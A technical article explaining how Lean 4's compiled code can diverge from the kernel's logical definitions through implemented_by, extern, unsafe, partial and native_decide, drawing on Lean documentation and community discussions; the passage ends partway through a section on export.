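# How compiled Lean code can differ from the definitions its proofs are about: implemented_by, extern, unsafe and csimp

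## How does one Lean definition become both a logical term and a running program?

Lean is both a proof assistant and a functional programming language. Mathematicians use it to state theorems and check their proofs by computer. Programmers use it to write software and can prove in the same language that the software meets a specification. The project began in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, came out at the start of 2021. De Moura and Ullrich describe it in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* as a reimplementation of Lean in Lean itself, with a compiler that produces C code.

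Lean processes an ordinary definition twice. Its kernel, the small part of the system that checks every definition and proof against the rules of the logic, stores a term for the name, called the logical definition. Theorems about the name are only about that term. Lean's compiler produces the runtime implementation, the code that runs when a program calls the name. The two normally give the same results, but no proof inside Lean guarantees this, and a programmer can deliberately make them differ. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` tell the compiler to run other code in place of the definition, with no proof that the other code agrees. `csimp` does something similar but requires a proof of equality, and `unsafe` marks code that the logic does not guarantee. Any such instruction to the compiler is a replacement. A mismatch is an input on which the runtime implementation and the logical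 definition give different results, so a theorem about the definition may not hold for the code that runs on that input.

### One function, two paths

A small function from the Lean manual, which lists the numbers below `n` in descending order, is enough to show where the paths part:

```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => []
  | n' + 1 => n' :: countdown n'
```

`countdown 3` is `[2, 1, 0]`. Lean first parses the text into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator, which translates Lean's surface language into its much simpler core type theory, expands notation, fills in the types that the programmer left out, and replaces the `match` with a call to an auxiliary function that distinguishes zero from a successor. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, calls the result a pre-definition. It is the last form that the compiler and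 the kernel share. The compiler receives it with the recursive call intact, but Lean translates it again before passing it to the kernel.

That translation is necessary because the core theory has no recursive definitions. Unrestricted recursion would ruin the logic: as the Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* explains, a proof could then appeal to itself, and an infinite loop could pass for an element of the empty type, from which every proposition follows. What the core theory has instead is a recursor for each inductive type. For the natural numbers, `Nat.rec` takes a result for zero and a rule that turns the result for `n'` into the result for `n' + 1`. Stripped of its bookkeeping, the kernel's `countdown` amounts to this:

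```
fun n => Nat.rec [] (fun n' rest => n' :: rest) n
```

The body of `countdown` no longer contains the name `countdown`. The real term is longer and uses a helper, built from the recursor, that provides the results for all smaller arguments. Since no well-typed use of a recursor can run forever, a successful translation is also a proof of termination.

The manual's second version, `countdown'`, doesn't fit this pattern. It tests `if n = 0` and otherwise recurses on `n - 1`. The recursive argument is a smaller number, but not a piece of `n` exposed by a pattern match, so Lean falls back on well-founded recursion, in which the logical definition recurses over a proof that some measure decreases at every call. The kernel's term then looks very different from what the programmer wrote. In *Determining whether a definition is recursive*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, Limperg (2023)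 wanted to detect recursive functions by looking for a function's name inside its own value. For a pair of functions that called each other, he found an application of a general operator, `WellFounded.fix`, with the original name "nowhere in sight".

To keep such terms usable, the elaborator proves equational lemmas about them. For `countdown`, these are `countdown 0 = []` and `countdown (n' + 1) = n' :: countdown n'`, the two lines of the source. So the kernel's term provably satisfies the equations the programmer wrote. By induction on `n`, only one function can satisfy them, so if the compiler implements them faithfully, which is assumed rather than proved, the compiled code must produce the same lists.

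### What the compiler does with its copy

The manual gives three reasons for compiling the recursive form. The compiler can then handle partial functions, which may have no termination proof, and `unsafe` functions, which bypass the kernel. The third reason is that recursors do not perform as a programmer expects. Lean is strict, meaning that it evaluates arguments before a call. A recursor would therefore compute the result for every smaller number before processing the current one, so a search that should stop at the first match would always run to the end.

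Much of what people have written about Lean's compiler describes an old one that has since been replaced. Cameron Zwarich, who finished the new compiler at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, announced the switch on the development branch in June 2025 (Zwarich (2025), in *New compiler has been enabled*). The new compiler reached users that August in Lean 4.22.0 (*Lean 4.22.0* (2025), in the Lean Language Reference). It is written in Lean, while the old one was written in C++. In a developer thread from the weeks before the switch (Dima (2025), in *Core.transform vs Expr.replace usage in new codegen*), Zwarich expected only the kernel and some utility functions to remain in C++.

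The rewrite of the code generator did not change where compilation separates from the kernel's version of a definition. According to Lean's interface documentation, the new code generator first looks for an "unsafe recursive version" of a declaration and takes the kernel's version only if there is none. The recursive version is an auxiliary copy of the function under a name ending in `_unsafe_rec`. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, described the consequence in a talk announcement, *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (Breitner, 2025), writing that the translation of recursion affects compiled code "namely not at all". In the early steps Dima describes, the compiler inlines the auxiliary matching functions, strips the `_unsafe_rec` suffix from names, and applies any `csimp` replacements. The code then passes into a normal form in which each intermediate result has a name, then into a lower-level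 intermediate representation, and then into one C file per Lean module, which a bundled C compiler turns into native code. Where no native code is available, an interpreter executes the intermediate representation directly.

For `countdown`, the C code tests whether `n` is zero, subtracts one, calls itself and allocates a list cell. The code for `countdown'` is nearly the same, although the kernel's terms for the two functions have little in common. The compiled code thus differs from the kernel's terms even though the program uses no attributes.

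The gap between the logical term and the compiled program is widest for functions marked `partial`. The programmer gives no termination argument, and the kernel has no equations for the function. It stores an opaque constant, which has a type and a guarantee that some value of that type exists, but no definition to unfold. One can mention a partial function in a theorem and prove that `f 3 = f 3`, but one cannot prove what `f 3` returns, even though the compiled program prints it. Opaque constants also serve for things that Lean's logic does not model. Floating-point numbers were the prominent case until `Float` stopped being an opaque type in August 2026, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records.

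### Proofs leave no trace in the running program

Lean functions can take proofs as arguments. This one reads an array and requires evidence that the index lies within bounds:

```
def lookup (a : Array Nat) (i : Nat) (h : i < a.size) : Nat := a[i]
```

Whoever calls `lookup` must supply the proof `h`, but no part of that proof reaches the executable, however long it is. Through proof erasure, the compiler replaces every nested proof with a placeholder. Its intermediate representation has a type called `erased`, which stands for types, propositions and proofs. The compiled program doesn't compute the proof, and it doesn't compare `i` with the array's size when it accesses the array. The alternative notation `a[i]!` needs no proof but tests the index on every access.

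The compiler can legitimately erase proofs because Lean's logic forbids results from depending on which proof a caller supplies. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal by definition. Lean also restricts taking a proof apart to produce data, which *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who write their own checkers, mentions among the differences between propositions and other types. Well-founded recursion depends on an exception to these restrictions. The kernel's version of `countdown'`, for example, recurses over a proof. Erasure removes that proof, so for functions of this kind the compiler could not translate the kernel's term and run the result, and it needs the recursive source instead.

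### Addition: a split on purpose

So far both paths have started from one pre-definition. For addition on the natural numbers, Lean's own library gives the compiler something else. Leaving out two annotations about memory management, the definition is:

```
@[extern "lean_nat_add"]
protected def Nat.add : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | n, .zero => n
  | n, .succ m => .succ (Nat.add n m)
```

In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and addition recurses on its second argument, removing one successor at a time. This suits induction, because a proof about `n + m` splits into the same two cases as the definition. As a program it would be too slow, since adding a million would take a million steps. The runtime therefore stores natural numbers in a compact special form, as it does arrays, strings and fixed-width integers, and the first line of the definition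 makes compiled code call a C function, `lean_nat_add`, that works on this form. *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?* (Jam, 2021) describes this trade-off correctly and asks whether one Lean function can also replace another at runtime, which `implemented_by` allows.

Lean contains no proof that `lean_nat_add` computes `Nat.add`, and an ordinary proof is impossible because the C function is not a term of the logic, so no theorem can mention it. Three things support the substitution, and few other replacements have all of them: the C code is short, practically every Lean program runs it, and everyone agrees on what addition is.

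Checking a proof that involves large numbers would be impractical in unary, so kernels also usually include an extension that operates directly on number literals. Addition therefore has at least three versions: the recursive definition, the kernel's extension, and the runtime's C function.

### Three ways to get a value

Someone who wants to know what `countdown 3` is can ask Lean in different ways, and the answers do not carry the same weight.

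```
example : countdown 3 = [2, 1, 0] := rfl
#eval countdown 3
example : countdown 3 = [2, 1, 0] := by native_decide
```

The first line is a proof by kernel reduction. `rfl` requires both sides to be equal by definition, and the kernel checks this by unfolding the logical definition until the two sides coincide. The tactic `decide` also relies on reduction. It finds a decision procedure for the proposition, reduces it, and succeeds if the result is "true". Neither method runs any compiled version of `countdown`, so no replacement can affect the result. Reduction is slower than running compiled code, however, and sometimes fails to finish. Either method may get stuck on `countdown'`, because reducing a function defined by well-founded recursion means reducing the proofs inside it.

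`#eval` compiles an expression and interprets it, using native code for any function that already has it, including all those in the standard library. A finished binary also runs native code. Both versions of the function return `[2, 1, 0]` immediately, as would a partial function, but evaluating them this way doesn't prove a theorem.

The `native_decide` tactic connects the logical term to the running program by accepting the result of compiled code as a proof. Through Lean 4.28, the proof contained the computation and a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the kernel called back into the compiler to evaluate the computation. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change that took effect in Lean 4.29. The tactic now runs the computation and, if the result is `true`, adds a new axiom asserting that result. In both versions, the theorem depends on the compiled code being correct,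 and a mismatch between that code and the logical definition can yield a false theorem.

### What a result rests on

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For most finished work, the list contains at most three axioms. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes these as standard and benign. If the list includes `sorryAx`, somebody left a gap in a proof. The list also shows when a proof relies on native evaluation. Breitner printed the list for one example before and after his change. The older list included `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, while the newer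 one has a single entry in their place, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, whose name identifies the theorem and the tactic responsible.

Axioms are one part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not proved. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the other parts, following a list by Mario Carneiro, who wrote the standard account of Lean's type theory. Anyone who relies on a proof trusts that the logic is sound, that the elaborator turned the source into the intended statement, that a kernel checked the proof, and that the hardware and operating system worked correctly. Lean 4.34.0, released in September 2026, fixed three soundness issues in the kernel that adversarial testing with AI had found, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Independent kernels written in Rust and Lean reduce the dependence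 on any single kernel.

Anyone who relies on a compiled program trusts all of this, and also trusts that the Lean compiler preserves the program's meaning when translating it to C, that the C compiler preserves it when translating to machine code, and that every `extern` and `implemented_by` replacement agrees with the definition it replaces. All Lean programs use the same two compilers, but any library can add more replacements. The axiom report for an ordinary theorem about `Nat.add` does not list `lean_nat_add`.

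## What do implemented_by and unsafe do?

The `extern` attribute on `Nat.add` makes compiled code call a C function. `implemented_by` makes it call another Lean function. Mac Malone posted a very small example in *implemented_by type error*, a discussion that Shastri (2022) started on the Lean community's chat:

```
@[noinline] def foo1 := 1
@[implemented_by foo1, noinline] def foo2 := 2
def foo := foo2
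```

The `noinline` markings only stop the compiler from copying one function's body into another, which keeps its output readable. In the logic, `foo2` is 2 and `foo` is `foo2`, so the kernel accepts `foo = 2` with the proof `rfl`. Malone then printed the compiler's intermediate representation of `foo`, which returns `foo1`, so a program that uses `foo` gets 1.

### The rules of implemented_by

According to Lean's documentation, `implemented_by` makes the compiler replace each call to a function with a call to the implementation named in the attribute. The compiler does not compile the original function and ignores any other compiler attributes on it, such as `@[inline]`. The attribute does not affect the kernel or the type checker, except where a tactic such as `native_decide` runs compiled code. Lean does not check that the implementation is equivalent to the original, and the documentation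 recommends `csimp` as the safer choice where it applies.

The original definition does not have to be executable, because the compiler never translates it. Shastri defined addition directly with the recursor `Nat.rec`, which the compiler could not translate at the time. He marked the function `noncomputable`, which means it has no code of its own, and named `Nat.add` as its implementation.

A logical definition can even specify a value without giving a procedure for finding it. The discussion *Extrinsic termination proofs for well founded recursion* contains an example, a general recursion operator called `fix`. If the recursion terminates on the given input, the logical definition of `fix` uses the axiom of choice to select the resulting value. If not, it returns an opaque value about which nobody can prove anything specific. No program can decide in general which case applies, so `implemented_by`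 gives compiled code a `partial` function that just keeps calling itself. The two should agree whenever the recursion terminates, but otherwise the program runs forever even though `fix` still has a value in the logic.

The old compiler generated no function called `foo2`, although Malone had expected one containing the code of `foo1`. He also tried combining the attribute with `export`, which gives a Lean function a fixed name so that C code can call it. The compiler again generated nothing, so a C program could not call the function by its exported name.

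### The type check, and what gets past it

Lean does compare the types of the two functions, and it rejects the attribute if they differ. Shastri started his discussion because Lean rejected his attribute with an error message that showed the same type, `Nat → Nat → Nat`, for both `Nat.add` and his function. The types differed in an annotation that Lean does not normally print. The parameters of `Nat.add` are marked `@&`, for "borrowed", which means that the function only reads its argument and leaves the caller responsible for releasing the memory. Mario Carneiro's fix was to write `@&` in the original function's type as well.

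Another user in the same discussion, Graham Leach-Krouse, ran into the same error in 2023 with a function that turns a string into bytes. His definition took each character's Unicode number, truncated it to eight bits and appended the result. He named `String.toUTF8`, which encodes the string properly, as the implementation. The two give the same bytes for plain English text, but for "é" the definition gives one byte and the implementation gives two. Leach-Krouse knew about this mistake in his definition, but Lean's error was unrelated to it. Once the borrow mark is added, the types match and the type check passes.

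The type check also exposed a bug. In *implemented_by and wf recursion*, Yoshida (2023) put the attribute on a function that takes an array and an index and that Lean could accept only by well-founded recursion. For such functions, Lean builds a helper that takes all the arguments packed into one, here called `myfun._unary`, and uses it to define the original function. Lean rejected the attribute because the implementation's type did not match the helper's. When Yoshida rewrote the implementation to take a packed argument, Lean rejected it again because its type did not match `myfun`'s.

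Carneiro guessed that Lean was copying the attribute from the function to its helper. Yoshida confirmed this by defining a new attribute that only recorded the names it was attached to, which turned out to be both `myfun._unary` and `myfun`. Carneiro's workaround was to write the recursive function without the attribute, then attach the attribute to a second, non-recursive function that calls it. Yoshida pointed out that a general ban on copying attributes would cause other problems because some functions in Lean's core library depend on their helpers inheriting certain attributes, although `implemented_by` should not be one of them. The type mismatch stopped the program from compiling, so the bug prevented a legitimate replacement but did not produce a wrong one.

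### When the compiler makes the replacement

Malone assumed that the compiler swapped in finished code at the very end, and so worried that ignoring the borrow marks could cause memory leaks. Carneiro read the old compiler's source and found that the swap happened about halfway through, well before the compiler inserted the instructions that count references to each object. He also explained that the swap had to come before inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's body into its callers, because otherwise it would copy the wrong body. Much of a compiler's optimization follows inlining, so the swap could not wait until the end.

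Lean has since replaced that compiler with one that works in three phases. In the base phase the code still has most of its type information, in the mono phase the compiler has eliminated polymorphism, and in the impure phase it deals with effects such as reference counting. Zwarich (2025) changed the handling of computed fields, which are values that Lean stores inside a data structure to avoid recomputing them, in June 2025. For a type with such fields, the compiler now replaces the constructors with their real implementations late in the base phase, and adjusts pattern matches as the code enters the mono phase. It probably replaces ordinary functions marked `implemented_by` in the base phase too, since Carneiro's point about inlining applies to any compiler.

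### What unsafe permits

An implementation can be an ordinary Lean function, as in Malone's example. More often it is one that the kernel would refuse, and the programmer marks it `unsafe`. *Unsafe declarations*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, has about the shortest possible example:

```
unsafe def y : Nat := y
```

This defines a number as itself. Without the `unsafe` marking, Lean would require a justification for the recursion, and there is none. The marking also lifts the rules about which inductive types are allowed. Aesop, a library that searches for proofs automatically, uses a group of types that refer to each other in a way the kernel forbids, so its developers declared them unsafe. The proofs Aesop finds are still reliable, because they are ordinary terms that the kernel checks like any others.

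Unsafe definitions have more freedom than `partial` ones. A partial definition must be a function, and its result type must have at least one value, while an unsafe definition need not satisfy either condition. The Lean Language Reference also describes a set of operations that only unsafe code may use. They fall outside the logic for different reasons:

- `unsafeCast` treats a value of one type as a value of any other type.
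- `ptrEq` tests whether two values are the same object in memory, and `ptrAddrUnsafe` returns an object's address. Both can distinguish values that the logic considers equal.
- `isExclusiveUnsafe` reports whether an object has only one reference to it, which depends on what the rest of the program is doing.
- `unsafeIO` performs side effects in the middle of a supposedly pure computation. The compiler, which assumes that pure code has no effects, may reorder, duplicate or delete the call, or move it to the program's start-up.

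Only unsafe declarations may refer to unsafe declarations, and a theorem can never be unsafe. Without these restrictions, a theorem could use `unsafeCast` to convert a proof of `True` into a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Forbidding only operations like `unsafeCast` would not be enough, because unlimited recursion alone can prove `False`.

Under the rule, if a comparison function uses `ptrEq`, it must be marked unsafe, and so must every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. Nobody could then prove a theorem about any of them. `implemented_by` avoids this because it is a separate instruction to the compiler. The kernel examines the term of a definition, and that term does not contain the name of the implementation. A safe function can therefore have an unsafe implementation, and its callers can be safe too.

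### A definition and an opaque constant

Lean's documentation gives one example for each of the two main uses. The first, `testEq`, makes an existing definition faster. It compares two arrays of natural numbers, and its logical definition is simply `as == bs`. The attribute `@[implemented_by testEqImpl]` directs the compiler to an unsafe function of the same type, which tries pointer equality first:

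```
ptrEq as bs || as == bs
```

Comparing two arrays normally means comparing their elements one by one, but the implementation can skip this if both arguments are the same object. In the logic, `testEq` has an ordinary definition, so `testEq as bs = (as == bs)` holds by `rfl`, and any theorem about `==` on arrays of natural numbers also applies to `testEq`. For instance, one can prove that `testEq as bs` is true exactly when the arrays are equal.

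There is a good argument that the compiled code agrees with this. When the arguments are different objects, the implementation evaluates the same expression as the definition. When they are the same object, the implementation returns true, and comparing the elements would too, because every natural number equals itself. But this argument can't be formalized in Lean, since no theorem may mention `testEqImpl`. It also depends on the element type, because the floating-point value NaN ("not a number") is not equal to itself under `==`. If someone adapted `testEq` to arrays of floats, comparing an array that contains NaN with itself would give false according to the definition and true in the compiled program.

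The second example, `printAddr`, has no definition to speed up. It takes a value of any type and prints the address at which that value lies in memory. An unsafe function, `printAddrImpl`, does the work with the help of `ptrAddrUnsafe`, and the safe name in front of it is an opaque constant:

```
@[implemented_by printAddrImpl]
opaque printAddr {α : Type u} (x : α) : IO Unit
```

`IO Unit` is the type of actions that interact with the outside world and return no useful value. As with any opaque constant, proofs can assume only that `printAddr` is some value of its type, and an action that does nothing is also a value of that type. So nobody can prove that `printAddr` prints an address, or even that it prints anything.

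One can still prove facts about `printAddr` that hold for every function, such as that `x = y` implies `printAddr x = printAddr y`. At run time two equal lists may have different addresses, in which case the program prints two different lines. This does not contradict the theorem, because the effect of an `IO` action can depend on the state of the world in which it runs. If an opaque function instead returned the address directly as a number, its compiled code would contradict the theorem that equal arguments give equal results. Making a constant opaque removes most of what one could prove about it, but its implementation must still behave like a function.

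Sometimes a programmer makes a constant opaque even though a definition is available. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, the unsafe function `Tree.fastBEq` compares two binary trees, using pointer equality as a shortcut for both whole trees and the values stored in them. The safe function it implements, `Tree.beq`, is an opaque constant rather than a definition of structural comparison, so nobody can prove even that `Tree.beq t t` is true. But the opaque constant also avoids the problem with NaN. `Tree.fastBEq` still returns true when it compares a tree containing NaN with itself, but the logic has no definition that would give a different answer.

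### Casts that save a traversal

Another common use of the pattern is to replace a function with `unsafeCast` when the function's input and output have the same form in memory. For example, `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers smaller than `n`, and each of its values consists of a number and a proof that the number is small enough. The compiler erases the proof, so a list of these values looks exactly like a list of natural numbers in memory. In the Lean Language Reference, a function `unFin` converts the first kind of list to the second by taking the number out of each element. Its implementation is just `unsafeCast`, which does nothing at run time. Proofs still use the element-by-element definition, and the manual proves from it that the output is as long as the input.

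The cast is correct only because of how Lean stores these values. Lean's documentation lists some conversions that are safe with the present runtime, such as those between a type and a quotient of it, or between a structure and its only field that is not a proof. If the representations differ, the program can interpret memory as the wrong kind of data. This is worse than a wrong answer because the program's behavior is then unpredictable.

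Zamiatin (2022), in *Code generation for what is essentially a no-op function*, describes a small programming language he had written in Lean, with a type `Expr n` for expressions whose free variables stay below the bound `n`. A function called `leftExtend` turned an `Expr n` into an `Expr (n + 1)`. He expected it to compile to nothing, since the expression stays the same, but the C code rebuilt every node. Carneiro suggested using `unsafeCast` behind `implemented_by`. When Zamiatin asked whether he could still reason about the function, Carneiro answered that the change made no difference to reasoning, but that Zamiatin now had to make sure the implementation matched the definition.

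The C code that Zamiatin had hoped to get rid of may have had an effect. For one kind of node, `emku`, the source of `leftExtend` creates a new node containing the number `n + 1`, whatever number the old node held, whereas a cast leaves the old number in place. If another function reads that number, the value in the compiled program may differ from the value in the logic.

### partial and `unsafe t`

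Lean also uses an opaque constant with an unsafe implementation for two features that don't require the programmer to write either attribute. One is `partial`. In *Understanding partial*, Rossel (2021) asked why an ordinary function may call a partial one without becoming partial itself. Henrik Böving replied by quoting the Lean 4 manual of the time. For a partial function, Lean generated an auxiliary unsafe definition, which could recurse freely, and then an opaque constant implemented by that definition. Callers refer to the constant, which is safe.

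The kernel does somewhat more for partial functions than for unsafe ones. It checks the body as though the function already existed with its stated type, which catches ordinary type errors, and then discards the body. It also requires the result type to have a value, which prevents partial functions from being used to prove `False`.

One can still prove things about code that calls a partial function, provided the proof doesn't depend on what the function does. The Lean Language Reference defines a partial `nextPrime`, which searches for the next prime number, and two functions that put its result into a sentence. One uses string interpolation and the other joins a list of words. The manual proves by `rfl` that the two functions are equal, and the same proof would work if `nextPrime` always returned 7.

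The other feature is the expression `unsafe t`, which a programmer can write inside an ordinary definition:

```
def sameObject (as bs : Array Nat) : Bool :=
  unsafe ptrEq as bs
```

Lean moves the expression after `unsafe` into an auxiliary unsafe definition. It then creates a constant of the same type that the logic cannot unfold, sets the auxiliary definition as its implementation, and replaces the original expression with the constant. This makes `sameObject` a safe function that anyone can call and mention in theorems. If `as = bs`, one can prove that `sameObject as bs = sameObject as as`, but when the two equal arrays are at different addresses, the compiled program returns false for the left side and true for the right. `printAddr` avoids this problem by being an `IO` action.

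This form is easy to miss in a review because a search for `implemented_by` will not find it, and the word `unsafe` appears inside a definition that is not itself unsafe. Aniva (2025), in *Unsafe prohibition flag in `Elab.Term.Context`*, asked for a setting that would make Lean reject such expressions, to keep proofs from executing arbitrary code while Lean checks them. Aniva acknowledged that top-level declarations could still run such code.

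### Replacing a whole data type

All the examples so far replace single functions. For arrays and strings, Lean replaces the representation of the whole type, using one at run time that is unrelated to the logical definition. Breitner (2023), in *implemented_by and rec*, tried to do the same for his own type without writing any C. He wanted a list that grows at its end, with constructors and pattern matching suited to proofs, but represented as an array at run time.

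His first step was to give the type's recursor, `RArray.rec`, an unsafe implementation that works on arrays. Functions that used pattern matching took no notice of it. The reason is that the compiler does not translate a `match` by means of the recursor. It uses a simpler function called `casesOn`, which finds out which constructor built a value and hands over that constructor's fields, without recursion. Breitner needed a second replacement:

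```
attribute [implemented_by RArray.casesOn_unsafe] RArray.casesOn
```

With this, Breitner's experiment worked, though he had hardly tested it, and he found the amount of unsafe code "quite scary". Changing a representation this way requires replacing every operation that builds values of the type or takes them apart. If one is missing, some part of the program will treat an array as a list node. He asked whether Lean might offer something more principled, like data refinement in the proof assistant Isabelle.

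Lean's compiler treats built-in types specially. According to Lean's interface documentation, separate steps remove pattern matches on natural numbers, integers, fixed-width integers, arrays, strings and several other types. Programmers cannot add their own types to this list. Arnez (2025), in *RFC*, proposed an attribute, `override_repr`, that would let them. His example was an infinite list. It is convenient in proofs to define one as a function from positions to elements, but a program that uses this definition can take quadratic time where linear time would do. A type that stores the first element and a delayed computation of the rest works better in programs, but nobody can prove in Lean's logic that this type has any values, so it is useless in proofs.

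With `override_repr`, the logic would use the first type and compiled code would use the second. The first type's constructors and field accessors would have no code until the programmer supplied it through `implemented_by`, `extern` or `csimp`. This would remove one danger of Breitner's approach, because an operation that someone forgot to replace would have no code and so could not misread the data. Zwarich supported the idea, but wanted a specification of how `casesOn` should work for such types, and assumed that general recursors would never work for them. He also asked that the new mechanism take over the special treatment of the built-in types, so that the compiler would not have to support two very similar mechanisms.

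## What does extern hand over to foreign code?

Lean's built-in types get most of their runtime behaviour from C functions, which the `extern` attribute connects to Lean names. An implementation named in `implemented_by` is a Lean function, and Lean compares its type with the original's. With `extern`, Lean has only the name of a C symbol or a fragment of C text. It derives the C function's expected signature from the Lean type and generates calls to match, without checking the C code.

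A programmer can put the `extern` attribute on an opaque constant, about whose value almost nothing can be proved, or on an ordinary definition such as `Nat.add`, which proofs still use. It also works on a `noncomputable` definition, which Lean could not otherwise compile.

### From a Lean type to a C signature

The `extern` attribute usually names a symbol, as in `@[extern "lean_nat_add"]`, and compiled code calls the C function with that name. According to Lean's interface documentation, the attribute can also name different symbols for different compiler backends, or supply an inline pattern such as `"#1 + #2"`. For an inline pattern, the compiler replaces the numbered marks with the call's arguments and inserts the result into the C file, so no separate foreign function is needed.

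According to the Lean Language Reference's *Foreign Function Interface*, Lean derives a named function's C signature by dropping every parameter that is a type or a proof, then translating each remaining type into a C type. For example, `String.getUTF8Byte` in Lean's *Init.Data.String.PosRaw* reads one byte of a string, and its `extern` attribute names the C function `lean_string_get_byte_fast`. The Lean function takes a string, a position and a proof that the position lies inside the string, and returns a `UInt8`. The C function receives only the string and the position, and returns a `uint8_t`. As with `lookup`, safe callers must have supplied the proof, so the C code can skip the bounds check.

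### Boxed values and reference counts

Fixed-width integers arrive as C integers of the same width, a `Char` as a 32-bit integer, and a `Float` as a `double`. These values are unboxed, meaning C gets the number itself. Most other values are boxed and arrive as a `lean_object *`, a word that either points to an object in memory or holds a small value directly. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Boxing*, the lowest bit is 0 for a pointer and 1 for a direct value, which occupies the remaining bits. The natural number 5 therefore arrives as the word 11, which is 5 shifted left by one bit, plus 1.

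Containers such as `Array` store boxed values, whatever their element type. A `UInt64` can be too large for the bits left beside the marker, so the runtime wraps it in a separate object (described in the documentation for a set of Rust bindings, docs.rs' *lean_rs_sys/ctor.rs*). C code therefore receives a `UInt64` argument as a plain number but a `UInt64` array element as a pointer.

Foreign code also has to take part in Lean's memory management. Every object in memory carries a count of the references to it, and the runtime frees the object when the count reaches zero. By default, a foreign function owns each object it receives. It must either pass the object to one other function that takes ownership or release it with `lean_dec`. If the Lean type marks a parameter as borrowed with `@&`, the function must not release the object, and it must call `lean_inc` before keeping a reference to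 the object or returning it. The caller always owns the return value.

### Mistakes that Lean cannot detect

If the C function computes the wrong answer, every compiled call returns that answer and Lean reports no error, even though every theorem about the Lean definition remains true.

A wrong type also goes unnoticed. The C function may be in a separately compiled file, and the linker matches C functions by name alone. If the function returns a `double` where the Lean type specifies a `UInt64`, the program still builds. Upgrading Lean can also introduce this fault into code that was correct. The Lean Language Reference describes the whole interface as unstable and designed for internal use. The C function that initializes a module takes two arguments in an older edition of the reference, but now takes one. Version 4.33.0 changed `lean_enable_initializer_execution`, a function that C programs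 call, to return a plain value instead of an object. The reference warns that callers who don't adapt will probably crash. The same release changed how some structures are represented in memory for C code.

According to the *lean rs sys* documentation on docs.rs, the Rust bindings mentioned above guard against this with a build script that hashes Lean's C header file and requires the hash to match an entry in a list of supported versions. The check detects a change in the header, but not a function written incorrectly for the right version.

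A function that fails to release an object leaks memory, and one that releases it too often lets the runtime free memory still in use. A wrong count can also change a value. Strings never change in the logic, but when a string has only one reference, the runtime saves time by modifying it in place. Suppose a C function borrows a string and stores the pointer for later without calling `lean_inc`. The count stays at one, so when the Lean program next replaces one ASCII character in the string with another, the runtime may overwrite the bytes at the stored pointer.

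The last danger is that an `extern` function can hide a side effect. For example, the C code for `roll : Unit → UInt8` might return a random byte. Its type describes a pure function, so `roll () = roll ()` is a theorem, but two calls in the program will usually return different bytes. Since `roll ()` contains no variables, the compiler may also lift it out of the function that calls it and evaluate it once at start-up, as it can with `unsafeIO`, so the program reuses the same byte. Declaring the result as an `IO` action avoids both problems.

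### How a string differs from its model

In the logic, as the Lean Language Reference's *Strings* explains, a `String` is a structure with two fields: an array of bytes, and a proof that the bytes are valid UTF-8, the encoding that spends one to four bytes on each character. At run time, a string is an object that contains:

- a header, which includes the reference count
- the number of bytes in use
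- the number of bytes allocated
- the number of characters
- the bytes themselves, with a zero byte at the end

For `"L∃∀N"` the byte count is 8 and the character count is 4, because ∃ and ∀ take three bytes each. The logical structure has no field for the character count, so in the logic a string's length follows from its bytes, whereas compiled code reads a stored count. A theorem about `String.length` therefore describes the compiled program only if every C function that builds a string stores the right count.

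The difference in layout also means that converting between byte arrays and strings, in either direction, copies all the bytes at run time, because the two are different kinds of object. In the logic, building a string from a byte array only pairs the array with a proof, and getting the array back only reads a field.

Earlier versions of Lean modelled a string as a list of characters, which is further from the machine's representation than the present array of bytes. LeanSearch has a copy of the library source from that time, including `String.Pos.isValid`, which tests whether a byte position falls on the boundary between characters. The logical definition goes through the list from the beginning. The `extern` attribute above it names a C function that takes constant time, because every byte of a UTF-8 character after the first starts with the bits 10, so checking one byte is enough. The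 two methods agree because of how UTF-8 works, but the attribute requires no proof of this. The present model makes it easier to argue that such methods agree.

Compiled code has not always matched the Lean definitions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a slicing function whose compiled code could return a whole string where the definition gives an empty one. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays a report of a bug in the runtime beneath verified code.

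### Numbers, and the kernel's own arithmetic

Arrays and fixed-width integers are handled like strings. An array is a wrapper around a list in the logic and a block of memory at run time. A `UInt8` is a vector of eight bits in the logic and a C integer at run time. In the logic, an `Int` is either a natural number or the negative of a successor, so −3 is `negSucc 2`. On a 64-bit machine, the runtime stores an `Int` directly if it fits in 63 bits and otherwise uses an arbitrary-precision library, usually GMP.

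The kernel, like compiled code, has fast arithmetic for natural numbers. According to the *Integers* section of the Lean Language Reference, both the kernel and the compiler override `Nat.gcd`, the greatest common divisor, so it has three implementations, counting its Lean definition, as addition does. The reference also states that the kernel and compiled code both represent natural numbers as efficient arbitrary-precision integers. If both use the same library, an error in it could give the same wrong answer in each, so comparing their results is a weaker test than it seems.

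`Float` was opaque until August 2026, when it gained a logical model. `rfl` now proves `0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3`, while compiled programs still use native arithmetic. Lean's developers compared the model with the native operations on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a test suite for floating-point arithmetic. They also rewrote the conversion from decimal notation, and the new version has passed more than five million tests. These results are good evidence that the model matches the compiled behavior, but they aren't a proof, because they cover only the inputs tested.

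### export, and a replacement without implemented_by

The `export` attribute, which gives a Lean function a fixed C name, works in the other direction. The caller need not be C code, however. One Lean declaration can export a symbol and another can import it:

```
@[export my_step]
def actual (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1

@[extern "my_step"]
def declared (n : Nat) : Nat := n
```

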